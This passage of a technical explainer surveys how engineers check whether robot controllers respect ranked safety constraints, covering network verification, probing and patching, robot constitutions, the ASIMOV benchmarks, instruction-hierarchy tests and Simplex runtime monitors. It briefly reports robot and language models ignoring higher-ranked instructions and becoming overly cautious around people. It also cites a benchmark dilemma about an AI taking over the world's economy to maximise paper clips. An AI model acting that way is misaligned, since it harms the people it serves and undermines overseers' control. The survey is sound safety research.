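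For a network that reads a camera, stating the property can be as hard as proving it. A typical problem is to determine whether the network's answer stays the same when every pixel of one image changes slightly. The result covers only images close to that one, while the hospital wants a result for every image that contains a person, a set that nobody can write down as a formula. One set of problems in the competition suggests a partial solution. It puts an image generator, which takes the distance to a vehicle as one of its inputs, in front of the tested network. A hospital could do the same with a generator of corridor images and prove a limit for every distance from 1 to 5 metres, but only for images that the generator can produce.

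A new format for the competition's problems can also express properties that compare several runs of the same network. A verifier could use it to check, for all delays at once, whether a longer delay ever makes the robot break the higher-ranked constraint.

A result reported as "verified" may not be a proof. SobolBox, another entrant, searches for violations by sampling and optimisation, and can report that a property holds after finding none. Its developer calls these results "high-confidence but unsound". Many proofs also assume exact arithmetic, so they don't account for rounding errors. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that a counterexample very close to the boundary may pass or fail depending on numerical details. The two-unit network has a margin of exactly 0 at a distance of 0, so a rounding error on the robot's processor could break the limit there even though the proof is correct.

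### Tabulating every input

If a network has few possible inputs, a verifier can run it on all of them. Serbinowska and colleagues did this with BehaVerify, their model-checking tool, for a drone on a 10 × 10 grid with 22 obstacles. A network received the positions of the drone and its goal and chose whether to move the drone in one of four directions or keep it still. The two positions consist of four coordinates with ten possible values each, so there are 10,000 possible inputs. BehaVerify recorded the network's choice for each input, and the model checker then explored how the drone would move over successive choices.

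The researchers trained two networks, each with one layer of 1,000 units. One reached an accuracy of 1.0 on its training data and the other 0.9995. The model checker proved that neither network ever flies the drone into an obstacle, and that the first always gets the drone to its goal, provided the goal isn't on an obstacle. The second sometimes kept the drone still, and because the drone's position and goal then stayed the same, the network kept it still forever.

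The results also show that the second drone had an alternative to stopping. The first network always found a safe route between free goals, and moves on the grid can be reversed, so a safe route existed from wherever the second drone stopped. If obstacle avoidance ranks above reaching the goal, the drone gave up the goal unnecessarily. An accuracy of 0.9995 would not have revealed this, because it measures how often choices are wrong and not their consequences.

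The longest of these checks took 33 seconds. The time a check takes depends on the number of possible inputs and hardly at all on the size of the network, so a table suits a large network with coarse inputs. If the hospital robot rounded each distance down to a multiple of 0.1 metres before passing it to the network, a table of 51 distances would cover every possible input, and the spike at 0.52 metres could never affect the robot. A camera image has far too many possible values for a table.

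### Making part of the policy linear

Designers can train a network that is easy to check instead of analysing a finished one. *POLICEd RL* (Bouvier, Nagpal and Mehr, 2024) does this for a constraint with a straight boundary. It defines a buffer just inside the boundary and makes the network affine (linear plus a constant) there. To do so, it adjusts each layer during training so that every ReLU unit stays either on or off throughout the buffer.

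Suppose the permitted zone ends 10 metres along a corridor and the buffer starts at 9.5. The policy commands a velocity of −0.2 metres per second at 9.5 metres and −0.4 at 10, where negative means back into the zone. Since the policy is linear between these two points, every command in the buffer is a weighted average of the two velocities. The robot therefore moves back from every point in the buffer and cannot cross it. In more dimensions the buffer has more corners, but checking the command at each corner is still enough.

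The robot's movement may not be exactly linear, so Bouvier and colleagues use *ε* for the largest difference between the real rate of approach to the boundary and the rate a linear model predicts. At each corner, the robot must retreat at a rate of at least 2*ε*. One *ε* covers the difference at the corner and the other the difference inside the buffer. The buffer must also be wide enough that the robot can't jump across it between two decisions.

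They tested the method on a simulated arm with seven joints that had to reach a target without entering a forbidden region. Each policy ran for 500 episodes:

| Method | Kept the constraint | Reached the target without breaking it |
|---|---|---|
| POLICEd RL | 100% | 93.4% |
| Same learning algorithm without the linear buffer | 28.4% | 12.0% |
| PPO-Barrier, which learns a barrier function | 86.2% | 86.2% |
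| CPO, which limits average violations | 89.9% | 2.0% |
| POLICEd RL trained without a penalty for violations | 41.6% | 41.6% |

A linear buffer makes a policy easy to check, but the last row shows that it doesn't make the policy safe by itself. Training still has to produce commands that pass at every corner.

The method has limits that matter for a ranking. A box in *n* dimensions has 2ⁿ corners, so ten dimensions give 1,024 and thirty give about a billion. The command must directly affect the constrained quantity's rate of change, as a velocity command does for position. The guarantee also fails if the estimate of *ε* is too low. Bouvier and colleagues calculate *ε* from sampled movements, so the proof relies on the samples including the worst case.

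The published method also handles only one constraint. If two buffers overlapped, and one required the robot to move left while the other required it to move right, no command could pass both sets of checks, and the designer would still have to decide which constraint takes priority. The buffer can also cause a needless sacrifice, because a robot that must always retreat when it is in the buffer can't deliver to a door 20 centimetres inside the zone's boundary.

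### Probing, ablation and patching

Current proof tools can't check the largest robot policies as a whole, so researchers study their parts. Much recent work concerns vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into motor commands. Researchers commonly use three methods.

Probing tests whether some fact can be read from a network's internal values. The researcher records those values in many situations and trains a simple classifier to predict the fact from them. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) probed five vision-language-action models and could identify the type of instruction with over 99% accuracy. The models often made little use of this information. With an empty instruction, one model, OpenVLA-OFT, still succeeded in 96% of runs on tasks where the scene made the goal clear, but in only 12% on a set of tasks where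 it didn't. When told not to do a task, π0.5 did it anyway in 29 of 30 runs. Likewise, a probe that finds "person ahead" inside the hospital robot's network would not show that the robot slows down for people.

Ablation removes part of a network, often by setting its values to zero, and observes what changes. Grant and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, additional networks that separate a model's internal values into features. Removing a single feature had no effect in 28% to 92% of the combinations of concept and task they examined. They suggest that several features share each concept, so a feature may matter even if removing it changes nothing. An ablation that does change behavior can also mislead. Setting any single layer of a model called X-VLA to zero reduced its success rate to 0%. If an engineer removed such a layer from the hospital robot and it then hit someone, this would not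 show that the layer encodes the priority of people over punctuality, because the robot may have lost the ability to do anything useful.

Activation patching copies internal values from one run into another. To find out where the hospital robot processes information about people, an engineer could record a run in which someone blocks the corridor, then copy one layer's values into a run in an empty corridor. If the robot slows down, that layer carries enough information to slow it. Grant and colleagues extended this to whole runs. They recorded π0.5's internal values during one task and inserted them while it faced a different scene and instruction. The simulated robot followed the first task's path in 99.6% of 1,968 episodes.

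They repeated the experiment with a real arm. The inserted values made it perform the recorded task in all 26 runs in one direction and in 18 of 26 in the other. It never performed that task without them. They then moved the object 10 to 15 centimetres, and the arm went to the old location in all 50 runs. Without the inserted values, it went to the moved object. They conclude that these values encode a movement towards fixed coordinates. However, they overwrote the last two layers of the part that generates movements, which left little later computation to correct for the new position. The experiment therefore shows what those layers carry, but not that the untouched policy ignores where objects are.

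Patching every part separately takes a long time, so researchers often use a faster, gradient-based estimate called attribution patching. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (Wulff and Cangelosi, 2026) compares the two methods on recorded demonstrations. The estimates closely matched the effects of real patching in the model GR00T N1.7 (correlation 0.946) but not in π0.5 (correlation 0.089). When the researchers reversed directions in the instruction, such as "left" and "right", the estimates for several layers of π0.5 were close to zero although real patching had a strong effect. An engineer relying on the estimates could therefore overlook the layers that matter most.

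Researchers can also steer a network by deliberately changing its internal values. Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, altered robots' behaviour this way in simulation and on a physical arm, without retraining. A successful change shows that the altered part of the network can affect the robot's behaviour, but not that it does so whenever someone is in the way.

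### From a suppressing unit to an ordering

Ablation can show that a unit suppresses the delivery routine, but this doesn't establish that safety always outranks delivery. In the two-unit network, an engineer might call *q* the brake, because removing it raises the speed at 5 metres from 1 to 4 metres per second. Yet *q* is 0 at every distance below 1.25 metres, where the limit is tightest. The limit holds there because the network multiplies *p* by 0.8, and it would still hold at every distance if *q* were removed. Adding the spike makes the robot break the limit at 0.52 metres, even though *q* still suppresses speed as before.

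Patching can also mislead in this network. At 3 metres *q* is 1.4, and copying that value into a run at 1 metre changes the speed from 0.8 to −0.6, so the robot backs away. No real input produces this combination of *p* and *q*, so the result is weak evidence of how the robot behaves in use.

To establish an ordering from a suppressing unit, an engineer must show that the unit responds in every conflict, that it outweighs the strongest command the delivery routine can give, and that this command has no other path to the motors. Suppose a "person" unit outputs a value from 0 to 1, which the network multiplies by −2 and adds to the speed, while the delivery routine adds at most 1.5. If the unit outputs 1, the total is at most −0.5 and the robot can't advance. If it outputs only 0.6 for someone half hidden by a door, the total can reach 0.3 and the robot can drive on. The unit must therefore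 output at least 0.75 whenever a person is in the way. Interpreting the unit thus identifies a smaller property to verify, which concerns only the part of the network before the unit.

Small networks with sparse wiring make some of these steps easier. Neural circuit policies, which Mathias Lechner, Ramin Hasani and colleagues introduced in 2020, have a layout based on a worm's nervous system. One of them kept a car in its lane with 19 neurons and 253 connections, few enough for an engineer to trace every path to the steering. But a larger network first reduced the camera image to 32 features, so the small circuit could respond only to those features. The neurons' values also build up and decay over time, so an inhibiting connection may take effect too late. And since lane keeping is a single task, it doesn't show how such a circuit would resolve a conflict between ranked constraints.

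### Where to test and why a robot failed

Even an unsuccessful proof attempt can help a tester decide where to look. Suppose a tool proves that the controller obeys the speed limit from 0 to 0.5 metres and from 0.6 to 5 metres, but runs out of time on the range between them. The tester can concentrate on those 10 centimetres. Trials 1 millimetre apart there would find 15 violations, whereas the earlier trials, 0.1 metres apart, found none.

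Interpreting a network can also help testers choose what to test. If a policy's movements may depend on fixed coordinates, the tester should place people where none stood in the training data. If a "person" unit responds weakly to someone half hidden by a door, the tester can vary how much of the person is visible and check whether the robot stops yielding when the unit's output falls below 0.75.

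After a failure, probing and patching can narrow down the cause. Suppose the hospital robot hits someone. If a probe that normally detects people finds no sign of the person in the network's early layers, the camera or the first stage of processing may have missed them. If the probe finds the person, the engineer can take values from a similar run in which the robot yielded and copy them into the failed run, one layer at a time. A layer whose copied values make the robot yield is a good place to start looking for the fault. *RoboIRS* (2026) uses a related comparison. It trains a linear classifier on internal values from successful and failed runs, then uses the result to steer a policy without changing its weights.

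If engineers retrain the network to repair the fault, a tool can automatically attempt the same proof on the new weights. An interpretation takes more work to update, because the new network may represent people in different units, which the engineers would have to find again.

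## What changes when the ranking is written in words for a language model?

When a language model plans a robot's actions, designers can write the ranking in ordinary sentences, but nothing guarantees that the model will follow it. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind system in which a model called Gemini Robotics ER 2 monitors the room, talks to people and plans the steps of a task. A vision-language-action model then turns each step into motor commands.

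Researchers call such a robot's list of written rules a "robot constitution." The hospital's could read: "1. Do not strike a person. 2. Stay inside the permitted zone. 3. Deliver on time. If rules conflict, follow the one with the lower number." Designers can put these sentences in the prompt, use them in training, or give them to a separate model that judges proposed actions.

If the constitution is in the prompt, the model reads it with each request and produces its answer from the whole text. No separate step discards the actions that break rule 1 before considering rule 2. *Gemini Robotics* (2025) describes further training Google DeepMind's planning models on questions about safe and unsafe actions. This training changes the network's weights, but it also leaves no filter for a verifier to inspect, as in lexicographic reinforcement learning.

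With a separate judge, ordinary code can at least ensure that every action is checked. *LEASH* (2026) adds a safety layer whose three gates share one written policy with the planner, so a mistake in the policy affects the planner and all three gates. A judge that only accepts or rejects actions, like the command verifier in an arbitration graph, can't settle a conflict in which every action breaks some rule.

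### How Google DeepMind built ASIMOV

*Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) introduces ASIMOV, a benchmark that tests whether models can use common sense to recognise hazards, such as serving peanuts to someone with an allergy.

One part began with ordinary images taken in homes and offices by cameras mounted on robots or worn by people. A model proposed a dangerous addition to each image, such as a small child beside the robot, and an image generator added it. The first model then wrote several contexts for each image, with matching instructions. Context can reverse the right answer. Grasping a chainsaw, for example, may suit a demolition robot but not a robot butler clearing a table. Other parts use injury reports from American hospitals and dilemmas based on science fiction or invented by a model. The validation set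 contains 2,273 instructions, and people labelled 1,140 of them as desirable or undesirable.

The same process produced the constitutions. For each imagined danger, the model wrote a rule, such as never pointing a running chainsaw at a living being. A procedure called auto-merge then kept a new rule only if the constitution did not already cover it and it created no ethical conflict. In another procedure, auto-amend, a model repeatedly invented a situation in which a rule gives a bad result and rewrote the rule to handle it. For example, Asimov's First Law could stop a robot from performing life-saving surgery because surgery injures the patient, so the amended law requires the robot to minimise harm.

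Neither procedure produces a ranking. Auto-merge is meant to leave out conflicting rules instead of ordering them, and Sermanet and colleagues acknowledge that conflicts can remain. The amended First Law requires weighing harms against each other within a single rule. One generated constitution puts other people's safety above the robot's goals, but it also requires the robot to follow instructions and to respect people's property, without specifying which of these two rules takes priority. If a nurse told the hospital robot to open a patient's locker, the constitution would not determine whether the robot should obey.

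*SciFi-Benchmark* (2025), a companion paper, includes a prompt that has a model choose which of two rules is more important. Designers could build a ranking from many such choices if the choices don't form a cycle, such as A above B, B above C and C above A. They would still have to test whether a robot follows that ranking.

### Results with and without a constitution

Sermanet and colleagues measured how often a model's judgments matched the human labels. Without a constitution, they asked whether an instruction was undesirable. With one, they asked whether it violated the constitution. They also ran a reversed condition, in which the prompt told the model to treat good as bad and bad as good, but still to follow any constitution. These are some of the results for Gemini 1.5 Pro:

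| Constitution | Normal | Reversed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| Asimov's three laws | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| Asimov's laws, amended ten times | 81.5% | 54.0% | 67.7% |
| 32 generated rules | 79.1% | 58.4% | 68.7% |
| 32 generated rules, amended five times | 86.7% | 74.6% | 80.6% |
| 128 generated rules, amended ten times | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

The paper's headline figure, 84.3%, is an average over the two conditions. In the normal condition, the model scored only 4.1 points higher with this constitution than with none, and the change of question may account for some of that gain. The much larger gain in the reversed condition suggests that the model was using the text and not only its own judgment. However, this constitution is about 298,000 characters long, which makes it slow to process and hard for people to review. Another, with 32 rules and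 about 12,500 characters, averaged 82.3%.

Amending improved the generated rules but made Asimov's laws worse. The effect of those laws also depended on the model. On the injury questions, they lowered Gemini 1.5 Pro's score from 89.7% to 87.6% and raised GPT-4 Turbo's from 90.6% to 92.0%. These differences amount to at most seven of the injury set's 319 instructions.

### Do these scores measure ranking?

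A high score on ASIMOV shows that a model often agrees with people about what is undesirable, but it is weak evidence that the model follows a ranking. The three words "Do no harm" scored 86.3% in the normal condition, slightly more than Asimov's laws, although they contain no ranking. In one of the benchmark's examples, someone tells a robot chef to leave the kitchen with the stove on. Only safety is at stake, so two models with opposite rankings would both object.

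When rules do conflict, asking about violations can penalise the right answer. Suppose the hospital robot can avoid a person only by leaving the zone. People would probably call leaving desirable, but a judge with a plain list of rules would correctly report that it breaks rule 2, and the benchmark would mark the judge wrong. Asimov's laws avoid this problem by including the exceptions in the rules. The hospital's rule could similarly be "Stay inside the zone unless leaving it is the only way to avoid striking a person." The judge would then have to know whether the robot could have avoided the person another way.

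The dilemmas come closest to testing a conflict. In one, an AI must make as many paper clips as possible and may not refuse a request, and the model chooses whether the AI should take over the world's economy to do so. But the score still measures agreement with a preferred answer, which a model can give without using any ranking in its prompt. *Emergent Alignment* (2026) has a similar limit. It uses a model to judge answers by an expanded set of Asimov's laws, but the "non-ethical" label records only that an answer broke at least one law.

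The successor benchmark, ASIMOV-2.0, tests stated constraints more directly. In *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) gave models 164 pairs of images and constraints and asked them to point to the objects that met the constraints. One robot, for example, could lift up to 10 kilograms with each arm, had to use both arms for anything from 10 to 20 kilograms, and could lift nothing heavier. The major models tested in September 2025 broke the constraints in 38.6% to 75% of cases. A robot model trained on 200 further examples broke them less often than any of these models. The training did not significantly affect its pointing accuracy, so the lower rate does not seem to come from a general loss of ability. However, the request itself asks for objects that meet the constraints, so the model never has to break one rule to follow another.

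Evaluations of the newest models come closer to testing an override. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports that the model stops a humanoid robot when a person is nearby and resumes the task once the area is clear. A related benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, measures whether the planner refuses unsafe actions and asks for help when it is uncertain. Both tests reward caution that the model may have learned in training, so passing them doesn't show that it would follow a different priority order written by the hospital. The model card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), also tells users not to use the model for safety-critical work such as healthcare, which would exclude the hospital robot.

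*LEASH* reports harm rates from 9.06% to 76.92% for six models that control robots and notes that some models become overly cautious around people. Like the error values in ScenicRules, these rates don't count priority violations. The excessive caution could include needless sacrifices, such as refusing to deliver medicine because someone is sitting across the room.

### Ranked instructions in direct conflict

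Researchers have tested ranking more directly in language models that don't control robots. They call a ranking of instruction sources, such as the developer and the user, an "instruction hierarchy." *IH-Benchmark* (2026) distinguishes following this hierarchy from ordinary instruction following because the hierarchy determines which instruction prevails when instructions conflict.

*Control Illusion* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) combined 100 writing tasks with six pairs of contradictory demands, such as answering only in English and answering only in French. Each demand in a pair had priority in half the tests, which made 1,200 test cases. In most of the tests, the higher-ranked demand was in the system message, which holds the developer's instructions, and the other was in the user's message. When given a single demand, six models obeyed it 74.8% to 90.8% of the time. When the demands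 conflicted, the models obeyed only the higher-ranked one an average of 9.6% to 45.8% of the time, depending on the model. Explicitly telling them to always follow the higher-ranked demand helped, but the best result was 63.8%.

A model that always wrote in English would be right in half the language tests, because English had priority in half of them. Geng and colleagues therefore put both demands in the user's message with no stated priority, to find out which one each model preferred. They found that the models strongly preferred certain demands, whichever had been assigned priority. These models date from 2024 or earlier, so the percentages may not apply to current models, but the same method can be used to test them.

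More recent models have done well with two levels of priority and much worse with many. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 853 tasks with up to 12 levels for *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents*. They assigned the instructions' priority numbers at random, so a model could not succeed by following its usual habits. A coding task might rank an instruction to indent with tabs above one to indent with spaces. *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026) reports scores of 42.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of ten models, and 39.5% for GPT-5.4, which had scored over 99% on tests with two levels.

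A model passed a task only if it followed every winning instruction, so these scores don't mean that the models resolved most conflicts wrongly. The coding tasks have six winning instructions on average, and a model that followed each one 87% of the time, independently of the others, would follow all six only about 43% of the time. Some failures may also have come from code that didn't work. But Zhang and colleagues found that scores fell as they added levels while keeping the number of winning instructions fixed, so the ranking itself made the tasks harder.

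*LUDIUS* (2026) comes closer to the hospital's problem because its models control a household robot. The study took 11 episodes that depend on house rules, such as whom to serve first, and reversed the relevant rules. Of 57 combinations of model and episode in which the robot had passed under the original rules, it also passed under the reversed rules in 56. This is good evidence that the models were reading the rules and not just following custom.

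The researchers tested only combinations that had already passed, so 56 out of 57 is not an overall success rate. Even if the combinations were independent, one failure in 57 would be consistent with a failure rate of up to about 8%. Reversing a rule about whom to serve first also differs from keeping two rules and reversing their priority, because the robot can follow the new rule without comparing it with another.

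### The order-swap test

To test whether a written ranking determines a robot's choice, a tester can keep the scene and both rules the same and reverse only their stated order. In the hospital's trolley test, the robot must either wait or take the shortcut through a restricted area. One prompt ranks the zone above punctuality, and the other ranks punctuality above the zone. Each scene has four possible results:

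| Zone ranked first | Punctuality ranked first | What decided the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Waits | Takes the shortcut | Probably the written order |
| Waits | Waits | Probably a preference for the zone |
| Takes the shortcut | Takes the shortcut | Probably a preference for punctuality |
| Takes the shortcut | Waits | Perhaps a misreading of the priority numbers |

The tester should score the two prompts for each scene as a pair. Suppose the robot waits in all 100 scenes when the zone comes first, but takes the shortcut in only 40 when punctuality comes first. It obeys the stated order in 140 of 200 trials, or 70%, yet its choice changes with the order in only 40% of the scenes. In the other 60, it stays in the zone regardless of the order.

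Several controls help to rule out other explanations:

1. Give the robot each rule alone, to check that it understands the rule and can follow it.
2. Give it both rules without an order. If it makes the same choice here as under both orders, a built-in preference is the likely cause.
3. Change where the rules appear in the prompt without changing their priority numbers. A robot that always follows the last rule it reads could otherwise appear to follow the ranking.
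4. Repeat each prompt, because a model that chooses at random will sometimes appear to swap.
5. Reword the rules while keeping their meaning. *IHEval* (2025) found that models did better when the higher-ranked instruction was the more strictly worded one, and worse when the lower-ranked one was.

The test works best for pairs of constraints where either order would be acceptable. If a prompt ranks punctuality above not striking people, designers will want the robot to refuse, and nobody should run that trial outside a simulator. A refusal would show that the model's training protects people even when the written ranking doesn't. This protection is useful, but it isn't evidence that the robot follows its ranking, and the hospital would have to check the protection again whenever the developer updates the model.

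A swap in one scene also doesn't establish strict priority, so the tester still has to vary the delay under each order.

### Words compared with formulas

Rules written in words cover situations nobody thought to put in a formula, which is their main advantage. A rule against harming people can apply to a knife, a hot stove or a bottle of medicine without a separate measure for each. Hospital staff can also read the rules and change them. Sermanet and colleagues give the example of a generated rule against touching door handles without adult supervision, which would be absurd for most robots but might suit a healthcare building.

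The same flexibility makes words ambiguous. In a live demonstration, Sermanet and colleagues' judge correctly allowed a user to cut a banana. In another, it objected because it classed the banana as fragile. It also objected to cutting an egg because it counted the egg as a living thing, which people disagree about. A formula can also be wrong, but its threshold stays the same from one case to the next.

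Small changes in notation can also matter. Zhang and colleagues found that changing only the prompt format lowered the scores of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 by more than 8%. The models were sensitive to the exact numbers used for priorities, even when the order stayed the same. A hospital that renumbered its rules from 1, 2, 3 to 10, 20, 30 would therefore need to repeat its tests.

A model's explanation of its choice may not match the cause. In Geng and colleagues' experiments, one Llama model mentioned the conflict in about 20% of its responses, but even then it followed the lower-ranked demand more often than the higher-ranked one (37.7% compared with 30.7%).

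Written reasoning can help diagnose an error. Jindal and colleagues asked a model to point to objects that a robot could touch without breaking a rule against anything hot from friction. The model's reasoning identified a smoking section of rope as the part to avoid, but its answer pointed to that section. The reasoning shows that it had misread the request as a search for objects that broke the rule. After training, the model listed every object, marked each as allowed or forbidden, and pointed only to allowed ones. Since the training examples taught it to write such lists, it could write one without using it to choose its answer. A tester could change one entry from "allowed" to "forbidden" and check whether the model stops pointing to that object.

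Designers can keep part of the ranking outside the model. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes layers of protection that include a separate low-level system for avoiding collisions. For rules that need judgment, a language model could label which rules each available action would break, and ordinary code could then compare the labels in order, as ETHAN does for an aircraft's plans. With three actions and three rules, the model would answer nine yes-or-no questions. A verifier could prove that the code applies the ranking to every combination of answers, and could test the answers separately against human labels. A wrong label could still lead to a wrong choice, but a reviewer could use the log to find which answer caused it.

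## Does the ordering survive on the physical robot?

A robot can hit someone even when its controller ranks the safety constraints correctly, because the ranking depends on sensor data and takes effect only through the motors. The robot may fail to detect the person, the higher-priority constraint may override the others too late, another program may keep driving the wheels, or the override itself may be dangerous.

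### Stopping in half a metre

Suppose the hospital robot is driving at 1.5 metres per second when someone steps into the corridor. The camera, detector, controller and brakes together take 0.15 seconds to respond, and the robot travels 1.5 × 0.15 = 0.225 metres in that time. It then brakes at 3 metres per second squared and needs another 1.5²/(2 × 3) = 0.375 metres to stop, for a total of 0.6 metres. If the person is 0.5 metres away, the robot hits them at about 0.77 metres per second, even though the controller correctly puts their safety above punctuality.

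To stop within 0.5 metres, the robot would have to drive at 1.34 metres per second or less, or cut its delay to 0.083 seconds. If the person is walking towards the robot at 1 metre per second, they cover 0.65 metres while it stops, so the gap must be at least 1.25 metres. The calculation must use the longest possible delay, because a robot that occasionally takes 0.3 seconds to respond needs 0.825 metres to stop on those occasions.

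A monitor that waits for a constraint to fail therefore always acts too late. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, distinguish states that satisfy a constraint now from states from which the system can keep satisfying it. A car heading towards a wall at 100 miles per hour from two feet away has not hit it yet, but no command can prevent the collision. The hospital robot has the same problem at 0.5 metres, so its controller has to act while the person is further away, or slow the robot before a doorway it can't see through.

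### Missed people, rival commands and harmful overrides

If a detector misses a person in one camera frame, the override is delayed but still starts. At 20 frames per second, each missed frame adds 0.05 seconds of delay, or 7.5 centimetres of travel. If the detector misses the person in every frame, the override never starts. A tester who measures only the share of frames with a correct detection can't tell these two cases apart.

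A more sensitive detector has fewer misses but more false alarms. Hobbs and colleagues contrast lift doors, which can reopen unnecessarily with little harm, with the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on F-16 fighter jets, which takes over when the aircraft is about to hit the ground. One pilot thought a single false activation would probably lead pilots to switch the system off and lose its protection.

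Even a timely override may not control the wheels. Suppose the navigation program and the safety program both send speeds to the same motor driver, which acts on the latest message. The safety program sends 0, the navigation program then sends 1.5, and the robot lurches forward until the next stop command arrives. The safety program's log would show a correct stop command every time. Engineers can prevent this by sending all commands through a single switch, or by having the override cut power to the motors. They also have to check the stages after arbitration, where clipping can change a correct command.

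The override can also do harm. If an F-16's inertial navigation fails, Auto GCAS could roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground, so the system has to detect such failures and stay inactive. *Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Thumm, Pelat and Althoff, 2023) notes that failsafe controllers can cause abrupt braking or aggressive steering. Suppose the hospital robot carries a tall load, with its centre of mass 0.9 metres above the floor and 0.25 metres behind the front wheels. It tips forward when it brakes harder than 9.81 × 0.25/0.9, or about 2.7 metres per second squared, so full braking at 3 would drop the load on the person the braking was meant to protect.

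### A simple controller above a learned one

The Simplex architecture, which dates from the 1990s, lets a simple backup controller override a complex one that nobody can fully verify. Engineers also call this approach runtime assurance, a term that also covers safety layers that adjust a command instead of replacing it. Auto GCAS, an automatic ground collision avoidance system, works like Simplex with a human as the complex controller. In May 2016, a student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and his F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The system rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

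On each cycle, a monitor predicts where the learned policy's command would take the robot. The switching condition accepts the command only if the backup could still keep the robot safe from there. Suppose the hospital robot checks every 0.05 seconds and its backup brakes to a stop. The robot travels 0.075 metres in one cycle, and the backup then needs 0.6 metres to stop it, so the monitor should hand control to the backup if the person is less than 0.675 metres away.

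The return condition determines when the learned policy regains control. An "unlatched" design returns control as soon as the danger condition clears, so a robot that has just stopped might repeatedly creep forward and brake. A "latched" design waits for a separate condition, such as a corridor that has stayed clear for two seconds. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) describes the traditional design as one in which the backup keeps control forever. A hospital robot built that way would stop for one visitor and block the corridor until someone reset it, needlessly sacrificing punctuality.

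The safety argument works by induction. The robot starts in a state where the backup can keep it safe. If the monitor accepts a command, the switching condition guarantees that the backup can also keep the robot safe from the next state. If the monitor rejects the command, the backup takes over and keeps the robot safe. The learned policy can therefore propose any command without affecting the proof. The monitor, the switch and the backup need the strongest evidence. The return condition does too if control can return to the policy before the monitor has checked the next command.

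Checks during operation can replace an advance proof of the backup controller, as Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) show in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*. The backup generates a complete plan that ends in a safe state, and the monitor checks it. If the next plan fails the check, the robot follows the last one that passed. The check and the model of the robot's motion must still be correct.

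This design gives the monitored constraints priority over the learned policy's objectives, but it doesn't rank the constraints against each other. Hobbs and colleagues describe an aircraft that is about to hit the ground and also about to leave its permitted airspace. With a separate monitor and backup for each danger, the aircraft may avoid the ground first and cross the boundary as a result. An integrated system could search for a manoeuvre that avoids both. If one exists, the modular system has crossed the boundary unnecessarily, even though every module worked as designed.

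The designers of Auto GCAS ranked its requirements explicitly: do no harm, then do not interfere, then prevent collisions. Hobbs and colleagues report that this order was critical to the system's acceptance, even though its purpose is to prevent collisions. The first requirement keeps the system from activating during aerial refuelling or after a sensor failure. The second keeps it inactive during landings, when the aircraft is supposed to approach the ground. A verifier who assumed that collision avoidance came first would record both behaviours as priority violations.

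### A delivery robot that passed in simulation

*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) tests a Simplex design on a wheeled delivery robot with a top speed of 1.5 metres per second. The robot had to stay within 1 metre of its planned path, as it would on a pavement. The researchers used two backup controllers, a slower one that could recover from more situations and a faster one. For each, they calculated in advance the positions and headings from which it could bring the robot back without breaking the 1-metre limit. The calculation took about 100 minutes per controller.

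They then made the main controller faulty by reversing its steering. In an idealised simulation, the monitor looked ahead by one control cycle, 0.05 seconds. Over 4,000 runs the robot never strayed more than 0.98 metres, as the theory predicted. The same look-ahead failed once the researchers added wheel slip and sensor noise, and it failed by much more on the physical robot. These are the largest deviations in trials on circular paths:

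| Look-ahead | Detailed simulation | Physical robot |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 seconds | 3.28 m | 11.44 m |
| 0.25 seconds | 1.22 m | 2.31 m |
| 0.5 seconds | 0.81 m | 1.11 m |
| 0.75 seconds | 0.47 m | 0.68 m |

The physical trials included tighter circles and switches between the two backups, so the columns are not strictly comparable. Still, 0.5 seconds appeared to be enough in simulation but was not enough on the physical robot. The three failures at that setting all involved the pair of backups, while either backup alone stayed within the limit. Jäger and colleagues trace the failures to direct switches to the faster backup during an override.

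The researchers found the 0.75-second look-ahead by trial, because their proof assumed a simpler robot. They suggest adding wheel slip, motor delay and acceleration limits to the advance calculation, which could make the look-ahead provable. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes a similar division of work, in which a runtime monitor enforces properties that come from verification, using thresholds that come from testing.

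With a look-ahead of 0.75 seconds, the physical robot made 70 interventions without breaking the limit. Even if these count as independent trials, they are consistent with a failure rate of up to about 4%. A longer look-ahead also makes the backup take over earlier, including when the main controller would have recovered by itself.

Jäger and colleagues also had a neural network, trained to imitate a human driver, control the robot for three runs of an urban test track with a look-ahead of 0.6 seconds. The robot strayed at most 0.41 metres, and the backup took over about once per run, for roughly a second at most. These runs show that the arrangement works with a learned policy, but they tested the override much less than reversed steering did because the policy rarely erred.

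Over about 82,000 cycles, the monitor took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst, out of a 50-millisecond control period. The slowest observed cycle isn't necessarily the slowest possible, and the researchers call for a formal timing analysis.

### What an override does to a learned policy

Jung, Anthony and colleagues (2024), in *RAIL*, measured how much a strict override reduces the performance of a policy trained on human demonstrations. Such a policy typically plans a series of movements, carries out the first few and plans again. Before the robot moves, their filter calculates the whole volume that the arm will sweep through and checks it for collisions, so it can't miss one between two planned positions. It also checks that the arm could come to a safe stop after those first movements. If either check fails, the robot follows the stopping plan saved from the previous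 cycle.

In one simulated task, an arm picked up a can among other objects and placed it in a bin. The researchers tested two kinds of policy, Diffusion Policy and ACT, with 250 runs each:

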